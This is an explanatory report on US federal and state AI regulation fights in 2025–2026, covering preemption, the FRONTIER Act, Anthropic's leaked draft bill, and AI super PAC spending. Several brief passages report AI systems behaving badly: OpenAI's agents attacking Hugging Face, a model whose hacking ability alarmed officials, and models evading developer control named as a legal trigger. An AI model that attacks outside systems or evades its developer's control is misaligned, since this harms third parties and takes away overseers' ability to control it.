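Republican leaders in the House tried again in November 2025. With Trump's support, they wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wanted states to be able to protect children from predatory apps and to control how much water and power data centres use. The House leaders gave up in early December.

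This coalition held together partly because its members only had to agree on what to block. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction can both want to keep state laws, even if neither cares much about the laws that matter to the other. For the same reason, Congress might break up the coalition by exempting the laws that most of its members care about. The Blackburn compromise was an early attempt at this.

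### The executive order and the White House framework

After the second defeat, Trump acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the money left over in a federal broadband programme after the networks are built.

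An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president has no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump also used the order to direct his advisers to propose a federal law that would leave state child-safety laws alone, an exception the White House apparently made in response to the groups that had defeated the moratorium.

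A Utah bill soon tested how far this concession went. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed a law much like California's SB 53, with similar size thresholds, but it also required large developers to publish a child protection plan if children were likely to use their chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

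Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* called the letter politically risky because voters in both parties worry about what chatbots do to children. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Local issues may explain much of that margin, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

On 20 March the White House published the legislative framework that the order had promised, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Only Congress could make the framework law, so lobbyists who had focused on the White House for more than a year then turned to Congress, as Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress*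 (2026) reported.

The administration's lawsuits may have had some effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had already postponed the original act once, so it might have weakened the act anyway. In Connecticut, by contrast, the governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

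### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to win over both parties by offering new federal rules in return for preemption. In June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers.

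Few opponents of preemption liked this trade. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported objections from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter warning that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court against state measures.

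In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that they drew it from the June draft. The bill would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would require them to publish transparency reports and undergo audits. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

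Section 9(b) would override the core of SB 53 and of Fiefia's proposal but leave in place most of what the child-safety groups wanted, which could separate those groups from the safety researchers. Fiefia said in December that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act divides authority in almost the same way. But Fiefia still objected to freezing state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI", and he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill.

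CCIA wants a single national standard, but it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. A company can want national rules mainly because it expects them to be weaker than state rules.

### How the industry side split

Technology companies and investors could support the proposed moratorium without agreeing on what federal rules should say. Their disagreements became harder to hide once Congress and the White House considered imposing real duties.

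The first open quarrel was inside the administration. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding security flaws that officials feared attacks on banks and infrastructure. The White House prepared an order to let the government examine new models before release. In May, David Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the order in a last-minute call, which surprised and angered the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article.

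Sacks feared that a voluntary system would turn into a mandatory one, in which companies needed permission to release a model. Trump signed a weaker order in June. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reported that it gave the government access up to 30 days before release instead of 90. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Advisor Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026), the White House stressed that the order created no licensing requirement.

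OpenAI moved away from the lightest approach at about the same time. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, it supported "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and strong safety standards, and said that no outside political group spoke for it. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had already asked for national rules rather than state ones when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but now it publicly asked for binding duties, two months after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

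Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an AI regulator, funded by the industry, that would set standards and try to prevent harm. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Many executives liked the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk each told Trump that they didn't. They worried about who would run the regulator and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it.

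Musk had supported SB 1047, so his objection to this plan can't simply reflect a dislike of regulation. The three men's worry resembles Stigler's theory of capture, except that the companies afraid of being shut out were among the richest in the world. These companies also had an obvious interest in avoiding a regulator designed by their rivals.

Investors who opposed new rules disagreed about what should protect the public instead. Sacks said in September that existing product-liability laws and anti-fraud measures were largely sufficient. Lawsuits can replace regulation only if AI developers can lose them, but Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had attacked SB 1047 because it made developers liable.

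On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nobody can enforce the accord, and Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had opposed a regulator only weeks earlier, so their companies' signatures are weak evidence of whether they would accept audits required by law.

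Some officials distrusted even the companies that asked for regulation. Vice President JD Vance said in September that their begging for it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Other officials told AI executives that the White House found it hard to build consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives phoned Trump directly.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates had expected the company to ask for more than the FRONTIER Act, and were angry that it asked for less in several ways.

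Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it on its own.

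The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. It draws on Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) and on comments by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They must meet official requirements | They register with the Commerce Department but can certify themselves |
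| Later rules | Regulators have broad power to write them | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or define a safe model |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The executive branch has stronger emergency powers | A federal court must decide |
| State laws | It overrides new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | It overrides similar duties, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
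| Company security and auditors' access | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Bullock predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft lets developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

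Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group that co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He said it would require the judge to consider how suspending a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but didn't mention the harm from leaving it running. If a model had a 10 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $2 billion, so suspending it would be worthwhile if that cost $1 billion. But the draft requires the judge to count only the $1 billion. A judge who had already found an imminent danger would be unlikely to ignore it, so the omission would matter most in close cases, where the developer's lawyers could rely on the text.

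Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. If he is right, the draft could leave the public less safe than having no federal law, at least in states that already regulate frontier AI.

Bullock was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier companies by proposing a bill. He also defended its weakest parts, arguing that someone who cares about safety might still limit the government's emergency powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to expect this. The administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

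Distrust of Trump explains why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not why the draft would restrict the states or let auditors certify themselves. Those provisions fit a company that wants to limit its costs and legal risks.

The draft also seemed to conflict with Anthropic's other positions. In June the company had said that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". It was a major donor to Public First Action, which campaigns against preemption.

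Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had always accepted narrow preemption in exchange for a very strong national standard. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that some members of Congress would not pass a law that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained. He said Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised revision.

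Cimino's argument about Congress was reasonable when Republicans controlled it. But a company that starts with a compromise usually ends up with less, and supporters of a stronger law would have to argue against the AI company best known for safety. thezvi feared that Anthropic was trying to get preemption passed in the last weeks of the Republican Congress.

### Where the companies stood in late 2026

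Few companies have said exactly what they would accept in a federal law, so some entries below are based on older positions, especially on SB 1047. Encode represents the safety groups.

| | Preemption | Outside audits | Liability | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | For | Opposed SB 1047, which required them | Against new liability for developers | Against rules that would discourage them |
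| OpenAI | Prefers national rules to state ones | For independent testing | Opposed SB 1047, which made developers liable | Mostly sells closed models, but has released some open ones |
| Anthropic | For narrow preemption with a strong federal standard | For, paid for by developers | Would leave state common law in place | Says it has never sought a ban, but warns of misuse |
| Google | Supported the 2025 moratorium | Hassabis wants independent testing and an industry-funded regulator | Opposed SB 1047 | Releases some open models, but keeps its best ones closed |
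| Meta | Supported the 2025 moratorium | Accepts them in the voluntary accord, but opposed Hassabis's regulator | Opposed SB 1047 | Against rules that would discourage them |
| Microsoft | Supported the 2025 moratorium | Nadella supports independent auditors | No clear position | Nadella wants both open and closed models to thrive |
| Encode | Against the version in Anthropic's draft | For, as in SB 1047 | For, as in SB 1047 | Backed SB 1047's rules for the largest open models |

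The companies agree most on preemption and least on who should check their models. The industry differs most from Encode on liability. Anthropic is the exception because it would leave state common law in place, but that only preserves whatever claims victims already have, whereas SB 1047 would have given the state new grounds to sue.

### Andreessen Horowitz's access to the White House

In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Andreessen Horowitz was regularly the first outside call that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides made about AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) attributes this to current and former aides, who usually spoke to the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune. One former White House official told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any AI proposal, according to the Revolving Door Project,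 a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government. The White House denied Bloomberg's report, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web.

The claim about access is well supported. Several people confirmed it to Bloomberg, and the firm had other connections to the administration. Marc Andreessen sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at the firm, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and helped write the December order on state laws. A month before the order, Andreessen had written that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." Bloomberg reported that the firm influenced the order too.

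The claim that McCune could veto any proposal is much more doubtful, because it comes from one unnamed official. If it were true, the June order on early access to models should never have reached Trump.

That same month, the blogger Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that the administration was acting against everything Andreessen Horowitz claimed to want. He recalled that Andreessen and Horowitz had said they supported Trump in 2024 for the sake of start-ups and AI. He concluded that they had really wanted access and power, since Trump was now "shutting down AI".

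Masnick had some evidence, since the administration had just forced Anthropic to suspend its best models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, so this could cost the firm money. According to *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, on the Greek news site Reporter, a White House official told CNBC that all such cooperation was voluntary and that companies made their own decisions about releases. Anthropic's three-week suspension makes it hard to believe that cooperation was voluntary in every case.

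But restricting the largest laboratories doesn't clearly hurt a firm that also invests in their smaller competitors. Horowitz had also left room for regulation in 2024. Describing Trump's view of AI approvingly, he said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that could attack banks might meet that standard.

Later events also mostly favored the firm. Trump declined to create the regulator Hassabis proposed and rejected calls for a slowdown, and the September accord was voluntary. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". Masnick was right that the firm didn't control the administration, but if he expected the break to last, he was wrong.

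It is also hard to tell how much of this Andreessen Horowitz caused. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang often urged the same light approach to regulation, and Trump already wanted to beat China. Sacks is a venture capitalist too, and ethics rules made his firm sell only some of its AI investments when he joined the administration. Some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Trump would have heard Andreessen Horowitz's main arguments from other investors even if the firm had not lobbied.

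The firm's access also did not secure enough votes in Congress, which rejected preemption twice in 2025 even though the White House supported it and Republicans controlled both houses.

### After the election

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November 2026. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than safety.

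On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. The Act would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

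A floor would give companies much less than they wanted, because they would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state law. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said in December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. A floor would produce that only if the states chose not to exceed it. Butler thought Congress could make this more likely by matching the strongest state protections.

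Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, if the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a broad range of incidents, a state law might give them only 72 hours but cover only the most serious ones. The state law would require faster reporting but cover fewer incidents, so one side could argue that it should survive and the other that it should fall.

Even a united Democratic Party can't pass Trahan's bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. Some Republicans may be willing to support the bill. Nathaniel Moran of Texas will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats, and more than two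 dozen members have joined it. But the caucus also promises to protect American leadership in AI, and joining it carries much less political risk than voting to override a president.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, so companies could face more laws like SB 53 while Congress argues about preemption. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to use the annual defence bill to stop such laws. By late November 2026, members of both parties were trying to use the next defence bill to tighten controls on AI chip sales to China.

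## Lobbying and election spending

A company that wants to change how Congress treats AI can pay lobbyists to persuade current members or pay for advertisements that help elect new ones. American law requires reports on both kinds of spending, but the reports have large gaps.

### What the disclosure rules reveal and hide

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies that employ lobbyists must file a report every three months. It gives their total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the bills their lobbyists discussed and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or a particular agency. It doesn't have to include which officials they met or what they asked for, so Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz could both list the FRONTIER Act while asking for opposite changes to it. The total covers every subject, so the report doesn't show how much Meta spends on AI rather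 than on privacy or tax.

Federal reports don't cover all lobbying. The law generally treats employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying, so a chief executive who phones the president doesn't have to register. The reports also leave out state campaigns, such as the one against SB 1047, and advertisements that urge the public to contact Congress.

Super PAC filings are more useful because they name donors and list payments. Their main weakness is timing, since the last full reports before the election of 3 November 2026 covered money received up to 14 October and the next came out a month after the vote. Super PACs had to report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but not who had just paid for them. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, during the period covered by the December filing, according to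 UA.News' *Super PAC Trumpa wydał 471 mln dolarów na wybory w USA*, so voters could not have learned of those gifts from the October report.

Filings can also hide who ultimately gets the money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

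The widest gap in disclosure is in gifts to 501(c)(4)s, whose donors can stay secret. Both main AI networks include such a group. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News, and the donors of most of the other half are not publicly known. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections. But if Anthropic's $40 million pays for staff and policy work, Public First Action can spend more of its other $40 million on candidates.

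The Democratic Party now requires candidates who want to join its official 2028 presidential primary debates to promise to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs and 501(c)(4)s buy in the primary, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The party can't stop the advertisements, and the rule exempts those that only discuss policy.

### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional elections, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrency. Its side won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation,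 an AI safety group, said politicians in both parties were scared that the AI industry would do the same.

Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two strategists, also does communications work for Fairshake. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025. At its launch, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*).

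Like Fairshake, Leading the Future works with both parties. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and to American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads. Public First has a similar structure. Public First Action funds Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

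| Network | Arms | Largest known donors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million |
| Public First | Public First Action, Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC | Anthropic gave $40 million, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million |
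| Guardrails Alliance | One super PAC | Technology workers |
| Meta | Forge the Future in Texas, Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, and two larger committees | Meta committed $65 million to the two larger committees |

Leading the Future presents itself as the voice of an industry and names several other backers, including Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. But almost all the money reported for its main committee came from one venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and one married couple, the Brockmans. They gave $75 million, almost 99 percent of the $75.98 million the committee had received by 14 October, according to Libnanews.

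Public First has more reported donors. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to its bipartisan super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. These gifts are much smaller than Anthropic's, but they show that some researchers and engineers are helping to fund this campaign with their own money.

Meta's committees focus on state elections. By June 2026 they had spent only $1.9 million, and the two largest were dormant, according to the unofficial tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. David Sacks backs another group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help or oppose. Its finances are harder to follow because it is a 501(c)(4), according to Axios' *AI influence network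 takes shape as cash piles up*.

### Money pledged, raised and spent

Leading the Future said it raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its main committee and two party arms reported little more than $50 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026).

Pledges could explain most of the $75 million difference. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave a further $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the Brockmans planned to give another $25 million but cancelled. If Leading the Future had already counted both amounts in 2025, they would account for two-thirds of the difference. The rest might be undisclosed gifts to Build American AI. The network hasn't published a breakdown, so this is a guess.

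The main committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves less than $1 million of its total for the following six and a half months. News reports continued to repeat the larger figures. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes the full $125 million to FEC filings, though the FEC's summary for the main committee shows $49 million less.

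Leading the Future's main committee paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees. Adding the full $52.16 million to what Think Big and American Mission spent on advertisements counts the transferred money twice.

| Network | Announced | Confirmed by filings or donors | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $76 million in the main committee by 14 October | At least $54 million |
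| Public First | $80 million | $40 million from Anthropic | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Guardrails Alliance | No total | Nearly $400,000 in hand at the end of June | More than $2 million |
| Meta | $65 million | No total | $1.9 million by June |

The spending totals for the first two networks, which add up to $117 million, come from a Bloomberg article published on NDTV Profit. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The networks' totals may include state races and issue advertising, which the tracker leaves out.

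Public First's figure of $63 million is especially hard to check. Koltai found that Public First Action had reported giving its three super PACs $24.3 million. Adding several million dollars from AI company employees still brings the total to less than half of $63 million.

On these figures, the campaign for stricter rules may have outspent the campaign against them, because one frontier company paid for much of the safety side. Both networks were small by the standards of American politics. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

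### Why the advertisements rarely mentioned AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for Think Big's message to Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and for American Mission's message calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also ran advertisements for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred that did not mention AI.

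Leading the Future wanted to discuss subjects that would move voters, such as immigration and the economy, rather than AI, which many of them dislike. The closest its Gober advertisement came to mentioning AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Fairshake had used the same method in 2024.

Unpopularity can't be the only reason for leaving AI out, because Public First did so too, and most voters agree with Public First about regulation. A simpler explanation is that few people choose a candidate because of AI policy. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, though it had risen faster than any other issue.

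The candidates know who paid for the advertisements. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly meant to send "a signal to other politicians". Politicians can learn from an advertisement about immigration that opposing the AI industry can hurt their chances of election, even if voters never learn that the industry paid for it.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

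The networks spent more on the Democratic primary for Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat than on any other race. Nadler was retiring and the seat was safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June would in effect choose his successor. Bores, a candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target.

Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, which supplies technology to the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir over its work for ICE, and pointed out that Lonsdale, a co-founder of the company, was helping to pay for the attacks.

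Public First spent about $15 million on Bores's behalf, though estimates vary depending on which committees they include. HR NEWS (2026) cites a total of about $13.2 million for the Public First network, based on FEC filings, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives a combined total of nearly $19 million for three AI-focused PACs. Dream NYC, a small committee that backed Bores, had only one donor in 2025, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic who gave $50,000.

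Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores 35 percent. Think Big's money could have decided the race, since persuading about one voter in fifty to switch from Bores to Lasher would account for the whole margin.

But Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul, Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC supported by Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Rogelberg reports that people expected him to win anyway. The $8 million against Bores and the $10 million for Lasher together roughly matched what the AI groups spent supporting Bores, so neither side had a clear financial advantage.

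Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by making him famous as an enemy of the AI industry. He said Leading the Future's spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Losing candidates often make such claims, but he came close to beating an opponent backed by the party establishment.

Leading the Future gained very little on policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores, so if the network wanted to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, it failed. On election night he told both groups of donors that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The network may also have wanted to frighten other politicians out of introducing AI bills, but success at that would be very hard to observe.

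### The results in November

According to early reports, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed for Congress won, as did 10 of the 17 Public First backed. NDTV Profit reported that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. In one of them, Mississippi Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost to Scott Colom (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026). NDTV Profit didn't name the other race, so Leading the Future's final total is either 41 or 42 wins.

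The table shows some of the races that attracted the most attention. The figures come from NDTV Profit; Stan, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026); UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*; and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

| Candidate | Spending by AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for her from American Mission and Building the Future | Lost |
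| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | $590,428 for him from American Mission, more than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | More than $500,000 for her from American Mission | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | More than $300,000 for him from Leading the Future, in the primary | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | More than $1.6 million for her from Public First, in the primary | Won |
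| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | More than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |

Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, joined the South Carolina race in the final weeks, when a seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points began to look vulnerable. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline".

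Party explains these results better than AI policy or a backlash against AI money does. Democrats won all over the country, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. The losers included some supported by Public First, whose money could hardly have made them look like supporters of deregulation. The war in Iran and the cost of living were also hurting Republicans, according to CBS News.

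Wiener's victory is hard to credit to Public First's money. The group spent about five times as much on Bores, who lost. Wiener might well have won without help, since he had represented San Francisco in the state senate for years and had written two of the country's best-known AI bills. Manny Rutinel's victory is a better sign that supporting regulation does a candidate no great harm. Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, made his record on AI central to his campaign and won a seat in the House with Public First's support.

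### Why 85 percent and 59 percent can't be compared

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races (85 percent), while those backed by Public First won 10 of 17 (59 percent). The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network chose to back, rather than how effective it was.

Suppose candidates in safe seats win 97 percent of the time and candidates in contested races win half the time, whatever the AI networks do. If Leading the Future backed 38 candidates in safe seats and 10 in contested races, we would expect about 42 to win. If Public First backed 4 in safe seats and 13 in contested races, we would expect about 10 to win. The numbers of safe seats are invented, but with a split like this, two networks with no influence on voters could finish with almost exactly the real results.

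According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spread its money widely, including to many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI. Public First backed fewer candidates and put much of its money into difficult primaries, such as Foushee's, which she won narrowly.

The percentages also reflect the Manhattan race inconsistently. Leading the Future opposed Bores but backed none of his rivals, so his defeat, its most expensive success, isn't among its 41 wins. Public First backed him, so the race counts as a loss for it. The percentages also give a candidate who got a few hundred thousand dollars the same weight as Graham, who got $4.8 million.

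Fairshake also won 85 percent of its races in 2024 (52 of 61), yet politicians saw it as terrifying and Leading the Future as a disappointment. Fairshake's reputation came from the hard races. It backed the winners in three Senate and nine House battlegrounds, and helped to defeat Brown, a powerful committee chairman. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio in 2026.

Using FEC records and independent ratings of each seat, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending, about $3 million of $59 million, had gone to contested general elections, the races that could decide which party controlled Congress. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First another $1.1 million.

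This count stopped a week before the vote, and including late spending on Graham would raise the share somewhat. The networks still spent most of their primary money on uncertain races, above all the $21.3 million that Sledge counted for and against Bores. In a safe district, the primary usually decides who wins the seat, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election, so the same money can reach a larger share of voters.

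When Leading the Future announced its support for Flint in the primary, Fox News described his Montana district as reliably Republican. Flint won the primary but lost in November. Leading the Future may have thought that supporting him was a low-risk way to gain an ally.

### What the exit polls measured

According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Stan reported that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

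The exit poll's 56 percent is hard to reconcile with AI's rank of 29th among 39 issues earlier in the year. Interest in AI probably grew after the summer's cyberattacks, but the questions also differed. Voters asked directly about AI and data centres can call them a major factor without weighing them against other issues, whereas a ranking makes voters compare AI with prices, jobs and health care. The exit poll therefore probably overstates how many people voted because of AI.

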